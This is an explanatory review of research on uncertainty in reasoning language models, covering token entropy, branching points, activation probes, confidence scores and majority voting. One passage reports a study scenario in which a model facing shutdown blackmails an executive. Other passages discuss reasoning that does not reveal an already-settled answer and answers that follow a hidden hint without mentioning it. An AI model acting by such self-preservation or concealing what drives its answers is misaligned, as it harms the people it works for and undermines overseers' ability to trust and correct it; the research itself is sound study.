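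They also used planning tokens in training, by giving them up to 20% more credit in successful solutions and a smaller penalty in failed ones. This usually beat standard training, for example by 6.1 percentage points on AIME 2024 for the untrained Qwen3-4B. Rewarding high entropy at all tokens instead scored only 57.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 77.6% for standard training. The results for that model need checking, though, because four of the six scores for the planning method are identical to those of an unrelated method in the same table.

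One group reports gains from concentrating on high-entropy tokens and the other from favouring planning tokens, although the two sets only partly overlap. Both results concern what helps a model learn, and neither identifies the tokens that a particular answer depends on.

### Looking for changes in the predicted answer

A more direct approach is to ask the model for its answer partway through a solution and look for places where the reply changes. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) proposes this method, called belief-shift branching, again for training. If the software cuts a solution at some point and samples two new continuations, their success or failure shows how promising the solution was at that point. Each cut requires generating more tokens, so it makes sense to cut where the outcome is still open.

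The method considers only line breaks, because a cut in the middle of a word or expression would produce trivial differences. At each candidate line break, the software appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and records the 20 most likely next tokens with their probabilities. It then compares each set of probabilities p with the set q at the following line break, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

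JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if they have no token in common. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.37. The software cuts before the passage with the largest divergence, so the new continuations replace that passage.

To compare this with entropy, the researchers took one solution per problem and estimated the chance of success at up to 128 line breaks, from 16 continuations at each. Every method picked ten line breaks. The researchers joined the success rates at those ten points with straight lines and added up the distances from the full curve, so a lower number is better:

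| Model and questions | Random | Entropy | Answer probe | Best belief-shift variant | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, AIME | 2.679 | 2.612 | 2.606 | 2.513 | 1.742 |
| OLMo-3-7B, AIME | 4.779 | 4.682 | 4.680 | 4.502 | 3.203 |
| Gemma-4-31B, AIME | 4.742 | 4.696 | 4.626 | 4.585 | 3.459 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, AIME | 4.474 | 4.409 | 4.371 | 4.335 | 3.091 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, GPQA | 5.210 | 5.089 | 5.087 | 4.815 | 3.542 |
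| OLMo-3-7B, GPQA | 7.580 | 7.489 | 7.415 | 7.089 | 5.725 |
| Gemma-4-31B, GPQA | 5.423 | 5.344 | 5.265 | 5.129 | 3.968 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, GPQA | 6.320 | 6.241 | 6.185 | 6.108 | 4.760 |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer probe beat entropy in all eight comparisons, but in three of them by 0.006 or less. On average, entropy closed 5% to 6% of the distance between random choice and the best possible choice, and the probe closed 7% to 9%.

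As the paper claims, a belief-shift method came first in every comparison. The winning variant was not always the same, but it always used the model's internal activations. The probe, which needs only the output probabilities, never came first.

No method could have reached the values in the last column. The search for the "best possible" points uses the estimated curve, including its random errors, which no signal in the text can predict.

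### How many turning points are real?

The paper's main illustration is a solution by OLMo-3.1-32B to a 2025 AIME problem about the area of a heptagon. The success rate changed by a total of 1.56 across the ten line breaks chosen using the probe, and by 0.44 across the ten chosen using entropy. All the probe's line breaks fell in the first 26% of the text, where the model repeatedly set up a calculation and corrected it. Six of the entropy-based ones fell in the last quarter, where all 16 continuations succeeded every time. The model could still phrase things in many ways there, but the answer no longer depended on the phrasing.

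*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* counts eight turning points in this solution, which are line breaks where the success rate changes by at least 0.25. With 16 continuations per estimate, that is a difference of only four successes. If the true success rate is 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 0.125, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.18.

In this solution, the estimates before the settled part mostly lay between 0.62 and 1. If the true rate had been constant at 0.8, about 12% of neighbouring estimates would still have differed by 0.25 or more by chance. If half of the 127 neighbouring pairs lay in a stretch with that constant rate, we would expect about eight turning points without any real change. The count of eight is therefore no evidence that the solution had any forks.

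The same noise inflates both totals. With a constant rate of 0.8, the estimates at a line break would differ by 0.11 on average, which adds up to about 1.1 over ten picks and 0.45 over four. Four of the entropy picks fell outside the settled part, and their total was 0.44. So the contrast between 1.56 and 0.44 comes mainly from the other six entropy picks, which fell where nothing could change any more. That part of the finding is solid, because a long run of line breaks with 16 successes out of 16 is hard to explain by luck.

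A small separate test compared the answers directly, using a trained Qwen model on six problems. New continuations gave a different answer 55% of the time at the one-third of line breaks with the largest belief shifts, and 24% of the time at the one-third with the smallest. The probe seems to contain information about where the answer could still change, but six problems are too few to show how much.

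Cuts at belief shifts also led to better training results in mathematics for OLMo-3-7B and Nemotron-9B. For OLMo-3-7B, the average over three benchmarks was 23.3% when the probe chose the cuts, 20.7% with cuts where the drawn tokens had been least probable, and 19.5% with cuts halfway through. For Nemotron-9B, the averages were 45.1%, 40.0% and 40.9%, in the same order. For Qwen3-4B, all three were within 0.1 points of each other. Choosing cuts by token uncertainty was hardly better than cutting halfway. On programming problems, the halfway cut did best for Nemotron-9B.

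The probe, like the confidence curves of Leang and colleagues, measures only what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point. In the mathematics experiments, the probe also read only the first token of the answer, which may not distinguish numbers that start alike. Reading four tokens instead raised the OLMo average from 23.3% to 26.8%.

### Sampling from the least certain token

If a token with low confidence marks a real fork, it should be a good place to start sampling. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea. The model first writes up to 2,048 tokens by greedy decoding. The method then finds the point of lowest confidence in this text, samples 32 continuations from there and takes a majority vote over their answers.

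With Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME, Fork-Think reached 81.8% accuracy using 14.2 million tokens. The usual method of sampling 32 complete responses reached 80.1% using 20.2 million. Across three models and three benchmarks, Fork-Think used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than the usual method, usually with similar accuracy.

But a further test suggests that the choice of token had little to do with this. With a DeepSeek model on the 2024 AIME, Al-Khalili and colleagues started from the point of *highest* confidence as well as the lowest. Accuracy was 86.0% in both cases, the same as with the highest-entropy token and with complete responses. Starting from the lowest-confidence point used about 5% fewer tokens.

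The formula for confidence also has a problem. Al-Khalili and colleagues define confidence as the average log probability of the ten most likely tokens. When a model is almost certain of one token, the other nine have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, so the average is lowest where the model is surest. Putting a minus sign in front of the formula would fix this.

The error may be only in the printed formula. However, the most common forking tokens they found were digits, brackets, variables and operators, and Wang, Yu and colleagues found parts of mathematical expressions among the tokens with the lowest entropy. The software may therefore have been selecting points where the model was confident. The savings don't depend on which kind of point it selected, since the highest-entropy and lowest-entropy points gave the same accuracy. Most of the savings probably come from writing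 the beginning of the solution once instead of 32 times.

### From single tokens to the whole text

Many applications need one number for an entire response. The entropy of a text follows from the token entropies by the chain rule:

H(text) = Σₜ E[H(Wₜ | text before t)]

Here Wₜ is the token at position t, and E is the average over the texts the model might have written up to that point. In the two-route example, the route contributes 0.97 bits and the answer adds 0.16 on average, for a total of 1.13 bits. Of these, 0.96 are uncertainty about the answer, and the other 0.17 are the uncertainty about the route that would remain if the answer were known.

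A popular shortcut is the mean token entropy, which is the sum of the token entropies in a text divided by its number of tokens. This average doesn't show how much uncertainty accumulated over the whole text. If a 100-token solution and a 1,000-token solution both average 0.3 bits per token, their totals are 30 and 300 bits, and the longer one had many more opportunities to go wrong.

The plain sum keeps this difference but also counts every harmless choice. Thirty even choices between "so" and "thus" add 30 bits without changing anything a reader cares about. Herbold and Lemmerich therefore argue that any statement about uncertainty should specify what is uncertain, such as the exact wording, the meaning, the tone or the correctness of the answer. Computing entropy over meanings requires a way to group texts that mean the same thing, which the token probabilities don't provide.

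*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj et al., 2026) directly compares the sum of token entropies with their average. It uses a sampler that develops 32 candidate texts in parallel and favours texts with high overall probability. The sampler repeatedly drops candidates with little weight and duplicates others. It already computes the next-token probabilities for every candidate, so it can add up their entropies without running the model again.

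They then measured how well each number separates problems that the model solved from problems that it didn't. These are the AUROC values:

| Model | MATH500: sum | MATH500: average | MATH500: length alone | GSM8K: sum | GSM8K: average | GSM8K: length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.825 | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.760 | 0.728 | 0.592 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.821 | 0.699 | 0.678 | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.479 |
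| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.824 | 0.531 | 0.722 | 0.686 | 0.697 | 0.493 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.390 | 0.852 | 0.733 | 0.691 | 0.626 |

On MATH500, dividing by length removed a lot of useful information. For the Llama model, the average predicted correctness worse than chance, while the sum was the best of the three numbers. But length alone did almost as well as the sum for that model, so the sum may have mostly measured length. On GSM8K, where length is only weakly related to correctness, the average did better for two of the four models.

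Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues get better results with a different kind of entropy. Rényi entropy is a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

H_α = 1/(1 − α) × log Σ pᵢ^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. Orders above 1 depend mostly on the most likely token, and lower orders give more weight to the alternatives. For α = 1/2, the exponential of the entropy has a concrete meaning. It is the smallest number of independent guesses that anyone would need on average to hit the model's next token:

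(Σ √pᵢ)²

For the three-token example with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, this is about 2.6 guesses. A token with a probability of 1 takes one guess.

The sum of these entropies over the text had AUROC values between 0.834 and 0.884 on MATH500, higher than the ordinary sum for every model. Its AUROC was also 0.022 to 0.044 higher than that of the log probability of the chosen text. The advantage held among texts of similar length, so the sum contains some information beyond length. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, declining to answer the 20% of problems with the highest sums raised accuracy on the problems answered from 75.8% to 86.0%.

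This is still uncertainty over wording, measured on candidates from a sampler biased toward probable texts. It also compares different problems, so much of what it detects may be differences in difficulty. Picking the good solutions out of 16 sampled for the *same* problem is a different task.

### Is token confidence just length?

Deep Think with Confidence, which Fu and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses that task. It gives every token a confidence score based on its k most likely candidates:

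c = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

The score goes up when the model is more confident, because the unlikely candidates become even less likely. In the three-token example, it rises from 1.41 at a temperature of 1 to 2.14 at a temperature of 0.5.

The method averages these scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and rates each reasoning path by its lowest window average. It can drop low-rated paths before a majority vote, or stop a path as soon as its window average falls below a threshold. It uses a window because a long stretch of low confidence may reveal a failing solution even if the average over the whole text looks normal.

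Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek distilled. She sampled 16 paths for each of 200 MATH500 and 300 GSM8K problems. To remove the effect of difficulty, she compared correct and incorrect paths only within the same problem:

| AUROC within a problem | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
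| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring shorter paths did at least as well as the confidence score. Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the rest was no better than chance on either set.

The main reason is the use of a minimum. A longer path has more windows, and the lowest of many values tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. This would hardly matter if the scores of neighbouring tokens were independent, because averaging 2,048 of them would shrink the fluctuations by a factor of about 45. But confidence drifts slowly over hundreds of tokens, and averaging does not remove that drift.

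Mallappa confirmed this within single paths, which rules out differences between problems or solutions as the cause. On MATH500, the lowest window score fell by 0.74 when she extended the measured part of a path from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. The drop was only 0.15 after she shuffled the same path's token scores, which removes the drift.

Many paths were also too short for the method to work as intended. Among the paths that reached an answer, 44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than one window, so the score of each was just its average confidence.

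She also measured confidence at words such as "Wait", which Wang, Yu and colleagues found to have among the highest entropy. On MATH500, confidence at these words fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the path's average and recovered over some 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect solutions, so a single dip didn't indicate whether the solution was going wrong. Incorrect solutions did have slightly more such words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8.

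The simplest way to save tokens, sampling fewer paths, worked best. With half the full number of tokens, it reached 90.0% accuracy on MATH500, while stopping paths early reached at most 88.4%. The methods were nearly equal on GSM8K. With so few problems, Mallappa couldn't distinguish differences of less than about one percentage point.

The audit covers one small model and two fairly easy sets of problems, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both correct and incorrect answers to compare. The method's developers reported their gains for much larger models and harder problems. Al-Khalili and colleagues also tested the method, using models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on AIME and GPQA. It was more accurate than a majority vote over 32 complete responses in seven of nine cases, equal in one and worse in one, and it used fewer tokens in eight.

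These results suggest that the method can be useful with stronger models, but they don't show what it measures. Al-Khalili and colleagues didn't include a version that drops the longest paths regardless of confidence. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the gains come from confidence, length or both.

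## Has the model settled on its answer before it writes its reasoning?

Most of the token entropy in a long solution is about wording and order, so a model could sample thousands of uncertain tokens even if its answer was settled before it started reasoning. Other runs would then reach the same answer, and the model's confidence in its final answer would be a good predictor of theirs.

One simple possibility is that the model arrives at its answer through the random draws. In the two-route example, the model would then have no answer before a route is drawn, only a probability of 0.614 for X. Another is that the model has an answer as soon as it has processed the question, and the reasoning follows from that answer instead of leading to it.

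Researchers can test these possibilities by resampling and by looking at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from activations, such as the answer the model will give. If the random draws determine the answer, answers will vary across new runs, and even a perfect early probe can only estimate the probability of each one. In the two-route example, no early probe could predict the final answer correctly in more than 61.4% of runs, because the draw that determines it hasn't happened yet. If the model already has its answer, new runs will agree, and a probe may be able to predict that answer before the first word of reasoning.

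The two tests can also give different results. Nearly every run on 17 × 24 may end in 408, even though the model has not computed that answer until it does the multiplication in its reasoning.

| Situation | New runs from the question | Answer in the activations at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The draws decide | Differ | Only the odds |
| The model already has the answer | Agree | Readable |
| The model will reliably work the answer out | Agree | Not yet there |

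### Reading the odds from the activations

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reasoning models carry information about paths they could take but don't. It finds that activations partway through the reasoning can predict the distribution of outcomes, which otherwise takes many sampled continuations to estimate. The paper concludes that models implicitly represent the space of possible paths.

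A weaker interpretation is that the probe may estimate the odds without finding anything that corresponds to the alternative paths. The outcome distribution depends on the question and the text so far, and the activations are computed from both. A probe could get the odds roughly right by detecting signs that a question is hard or that the text is close to a conclusion.

Zur and colleagues also steered the models by changing their activations during generation to influence what came next. The more uncertain a model was at a token, the more easily they could steer it, which they take as a sign that the model had not yet committed to an answer.

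Some of that correlation could arise even if steering were equally strong everywhere. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer, log(p/(1 − p)), an answer at 50% rises to 73%, but an answer at 2% rises only to 5%. The result is consistent with steering working while the outcome is open, but it needn't mean that the model becomes more resistant once it has committed.

*U-Space* (2026) measures uncertainty from the activations at each token and sorts it into four kinds, including ambiguity. In its experiments, steering a model along the directions it finds in the activations can make the model more uncertain, so these directions affect uncertainty as well as indicate it.

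### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues found that how early the answer becomes readable depends on the difficulty of the question. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a checked version of the MMLU exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA.

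They cut each reasoning path at many points and predicted the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

- A probe read the activations for all the text up to the cut.
- Forced answering made the model choose a letter immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the answer it indicated, or replied "N/A" if there was none yet.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the accuracy curves rose. A difference near 0 means that the answer became readable inside the model at about the same rate as in the text:

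| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is stark for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the difference on hard questions is still more than half the difference on easy ones, so difficulty doesn't explain everything.

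Model size also matters. With the smallest DeepSeek model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe performed near chance at the start of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half. A small model may have to work out answers that a large model can recall from memory.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already strongly confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading didn't change.

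"Performative" is a strong word for what they measured. The monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" until the text indicated an answer, so the gap mainly shows that the text hadn't indicated one yet. Going through the options can also be a real check on the answer. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 the reasoning turned to Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to a different answer.

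The experiments with stopping early show how many tokens such checks use and how much accuracy they add. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe reached 95%, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the later reasoning therefore made no difference to the answer, though some of it did.

They also counted the steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. There were 0.020 such events per step in the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses where the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout, and 0.045 in the others. This is a smaller difference than they suggest when they write in the abstract that these events occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. A "wait" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, though confident responses contain such events too. Whether the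 probe shifted before or after the matching words in the text varied with the model, the dataset and the length of the window that the researchers searched.

When the probe's confidence is high from the start and well calibrated, as it was for DeepSeek-R1, other runs should mostly reach the same answer, so the final-answer confidence should be close to the marginal answer probability. A large gap between the two, as in the two-route example, occurs on questions where the model settles on its answer while reasoning.

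### Can activations show that an answer is right?

A model that has settled on an answer can still be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted correctness instead. Reasoning models often reach a provisional answer, write something like "wait" and try again. The researchers split the reasoning at such words and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark each provisional answer as right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict these marks from the model's activations at the end of each piece.

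The paper tested six open-weight models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles. The best results came from larger models, with an AUROC above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. The paper summarises its calibration errors as below 0.1, which is true for most of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, but three had errors of 0.13 or 0.14.

The probe could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH set, it was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% accurate halfway through, and 79% accurate at its best. The early signal may be about the problem rather than the answer, because a probe that recognises easy problems will also predict correct answers to them. Mallappa's comparison within the same problem would separate these two explanations,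 but Zhang and colleagues compare across problems.

The probes also generalized poorly across subjects. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.82 on that subject but 0.56 on logic puzzles, which is close to chance. On AIME, its AUROC was 0.69 and its calibration error was 0.25. If the model had a general internal representation of whether its answer is correct, a probe for it should generalize better.

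Stopping the reasoning once a probe of the model's activations was confident that the answer was correct saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. The models often kept reasoning even when their activations already contained usable evidence that the answer was correct.

### Sentences that turn the outcome

Probes show when information is present, but not which part of the reasoning the answer depends on. To find that part, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and ten problems that it solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning path, averaging about 144 sentences, and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence.

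Sampling a replacement often gives the same sentence in other words, which reveals nothing about its importance. They therefore kept only replacements with a different meaning and compared the answers that followed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a after a different sentence, and q(a) is its probability after the original one. If the original sentence leads to the correct answer 80% of the time and the replacement leads to it 40% of the time, the importance is 0.38. If the replacement leads to it 78% of the time, the importance is about 0.001.

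Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the highest importance. With forced answering, calculations ranked highest instead. Both rankings can be right, because a calculation gives the model a result it couldn't state before, which changes the forced answer. But the calculation usually follows once the model has chosen a method, so the outcome distribution has already moved by then.

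One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has three digits, and each of the other four 6s adds four. The model was at first heading for 20, which comes from counting four binary digits for every base-16 digit. The chance of success fell over sentences 6 to 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. It reached the decimal value, 419,430, many sentences later. Forced answering did not detect the change at sentence 13, because the model had chosen a method that would lead to 19 but had not yet worked out the answer.

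This is the case in the third row of the table above, where the model will probably work out the result but doesn't have it yet. An early probe of the answer could miss that result in the same way.

Bogdan and colleagues chose problems with uncertain outcomes, so their results can't show how often a single sentence is decisive in general. They also compared the importance scores with attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, and found modest positive rank correlations of about 0.2.

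### Hints that work without a turning point

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from largely the same group, found a case where the model's answer does not shift suddenly. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model MMLU questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted wrong answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning path that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

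They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first sentence of the path and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer rose as they kept more of the path, usually without a spike at any one sentence. The 2026 ICLR conference version of *Thought Branches* describes the influence as "smooth and cumulative".

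The rise was bound to happen because every chosen path ended in the hinted answer. The finding is that the rise was gradual. The ten individual curves that the researchers plotted were mostly gradual too, which matters because an average over 40 questions could look smooth even if every path had a jump somewhere.

A hint could change the model's answer by slightly shifting many small judgements. As a made-up example, suppose the answer depends on the majority of 21 independent judgements, each with a 50% chance of favouring B. The model then answers B in 50% of runs. If a hint raises each judgement's chance of favouring B to 60%, the model answers B in 83% of runs. One such judgement might be whether to double-check. In the full set of reasoning paths, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

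Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and distinguish it from picking the hinted answer first and then inventing reasons for it. They also cite earlier work in which more than 80% of hints failed to change the answer. This is weaker evidence than the curves, because a hint could fail on most questions and still fix the answer at once on the rest. If the model had fixed its answer before writing, there would be no reason to expect the first sentences of its reasoning to move an unhinted model gradually toward the same answer.

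In another test, Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job candidates to an interview. Even influential sentences typically changed the rate of "yes" decisions by only a few percentage points. When the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" appeared, the decision was "no" in 99% of cases, but the sentence itself had a tiny effect because the text before it had already determined the decision. For the same reason, final-answer confidence is weak evidence of how a model arrived at its answer.

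Sudden changes are therefore compatible with changes spread over many steps. The jumps that Bigelow and colleagues found at single tokens and the turn at sentence 13 both involve something that the later text builds on, such as a name or a method. When a decision depends on many considerations, the outcome can shift a little at almost every step. With 100 continuations per sentence, the typical sampling error is up to five percentage points, so small shifts are hard to detect individually even when they add up to a large one.

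### Why inserted text often does less

Researchers often test a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence and seeing what changes. Macar and colleagues compared the effects of inserted sentences with those of sentences the model itself produced at the same point. In their scenario, a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. In the reasoning paths they studied, the model went on to blackmail him.

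In one study, researchers inserted sentences into a model's reasoning that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause. Some were handwritten, some came from other models and some came from the same model in a different context. For comparison, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while the sampled ones could eliminate it for some targets.

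In their later presentation, Macar and colleagues explain that a sentence the model wouldn't have written triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. This explanation only partly fits the immediate effects. In the blackmail scenario, 62% to 65% of the foreign sentences changed the plan in the text right after them, compared with 67% of the model's own sentences, though the changes from the foreign sentences apparently didn't last. The model's own sentences, such as "However, that's speculative", which responds to the thought before it, may also have been more specific than foreign ones such as "But I'm not sure", which could appear anywhere.

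A similar recovery can happen when researchers remove a sentence, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Their importance score was 0.001 to 0.003, about the value a shift of two or three percentage points would produce. Plans were harder to remove and had a larger effect on the decision.

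The martingale property constrains the average over sentences the model might write, so a sentence from another source that the model would almost never write could have any effect, including a strong one. In mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan 65% of the time, compared with 55% for sentences the model wrote itself.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) has a clearer counterexample. It inserts a tag into a faulty solution that gives the confidence in the reasoning as low (10%) or high. These are the percentages of continuations that corrected the error:

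| Model | No tag | High-confidence tag | Low-confidence tag | Low-confidence tag, with an instruction to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.4 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama | 13.4 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 32.5 |
| Mistral | 6.6 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 38.5 |

The two tags have the same form, so the difference in their effects must come from the stated confidence, not the interruption. Text the model didn't write can clearly matter, at least when it bears on whether to check a calculation. *Thought Branches* supports a narrower conclusion, that a thought with little effect when inserted might still have mattered had the model arrived at it by itself.

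### Resampled probabilities and stated beliefs

If the base text is itself a random draw, resampled outcome probabilities form a martingale by construction, meaning that the expected next value always equals the current one. Forced answers may not follow this rule. In the base-16 problem, anyone who expected the model to finish its conversion correctly could have predicted that its forced answer would change to 19. Beliefs that a model expresses in its text can also change predictably, and the Martingale Score of He and colleagues tests whether they tend to move further in the direction the model initially leaned.

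A judge model, GPT-4o, rates the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The researchers then fit a straight line across many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

Here b is the earlier belief, Δb is the change to the next one, and the slope, β₁, is the score. If beliefs followed the martingale property, the slope would be zero. A positive slope means that higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1 and a balance point of 0.5, a belief of 0.60 moves to 0.61 on average after one step and to about 0.76 after ten.

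They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero.

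Instructions made little difference to the average score, which was 0.072 with a prompt for critical thinking, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with a prompt to stick to the initial belief. All three negative scores for ordinary reasoning came from that last prompt, even though it was meant to increase entrenchment.

Random errors in the judge's ratings can't explain the positive scores. If the judge rates an opening too high, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope down. A more serious alternative is that the model reveals a settled view gradually. Suppose a model is certain to answer "yes" but opens with a cautious sentence and closes with a firm one, and the judge's rating rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Ratings that start out leaning toward "no" would fall in the same way, and the slope would be positive even though the outcome probabilities had not changed. The monitor in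 *Reasoning Theater* lagged behind the probe on easy questions for a similar reason.

He and colleagues say explicitly that they measure expressed beliefs, so this affects the interpretation more than the result. Their best argument that entrenchment does harm is that set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. They describe this link as causal, but it is a correlation across set-ups, even with statistical controls. They concede that they couldn't show it for the paper decisions.

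### Making repeated answers settle

Kim and colleagues studied the other kind of drift, which appears when a model writes a series of answers to the same question. For each position in the series, they computed the exact probabilities of the answer options, given the earlier answers.

Kim and colleagues removed most of the early drift by changing the prompt. They first asked the question several times in separate runs, then listed those answers in the prompt as seeds before the series began. With five seeds, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities on a commonsense question stayed nearly level from the start. Kim and colleagues suggest that the seeds work as a rough summary of the model's uncertainty. If all five agree, the model tends to repeat that answer, and if they differ, it spreads its probability over several answers. Without seeds, the prompt contains this information only after the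 model has given a few answers.

They also fine-tuned models to avoid the early drift without needing the extra answers, by penalizing inconsistency between predictions at different points in the series. They report much less drift on multiple-choice benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy.

A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, as they point out. The probability of an option could predictably rise after some series of answers and fall after others while the average stayed level. A stable average also doesn't mean the answers are correct, because all the seed answers may repeat the same mistake.

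## What do repeated samples show that one answer cannot?

When a user runs a model on the same question many times, the share of runs that give a particular answer estimates its marginal answer probability, because each run samples its reasoning path according to the model's own probabilities. In the two-route example, 100 runs would give X about 61 times and Y about 39 times, although 97% of single runs would end with a final-answer confidence of at least 0.95. Counting requires only the finished answers, so it also works with services that hide the reasoning and the token probabilities.

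### Voting on the answer

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) got better answers by sampling several reasoning paths and returning the most frequent answer, a method they called self-consistency. They expected correct reasoning to agree more often than mistakes do, because many different derivations lead to the right answer.

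In one example, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question asks for the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40 miles. One sampled path subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both gave the correct answer, 25 miles.

Google's PaLM-540B answered 74.4% of the GSM8K problems correctly with 40 samples per question, compared with 56.5% using greedy decoding. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that five or ten samples are enough to get most of the gain.

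Weighting each vote by the probability of its whole text gave an accuracy of only 59.9% on GSM8K. This weighting counts the same probability twice, as the weights in Forking Paths Analysis do.

A vote over repeated runs picks the most probable answer more often than a single run does, whether or not that answer is right. In the two-route example, X wins 78% of votes with 11 runs and 99% with 101 runs. Compared with a single run, the 101-run vote raises accuracy from 61% to 99% if X is correct, but lowers it from 39% to 1% if Y is correct.

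*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most hard science problems. Neither the agreement between a few samples nor their token entropy could identify the problems where a vote would help. Voting may still not have lowered the average score, because a drop from 10% to 0% on one problem is smaller than a rise from 60% to 100% on another.

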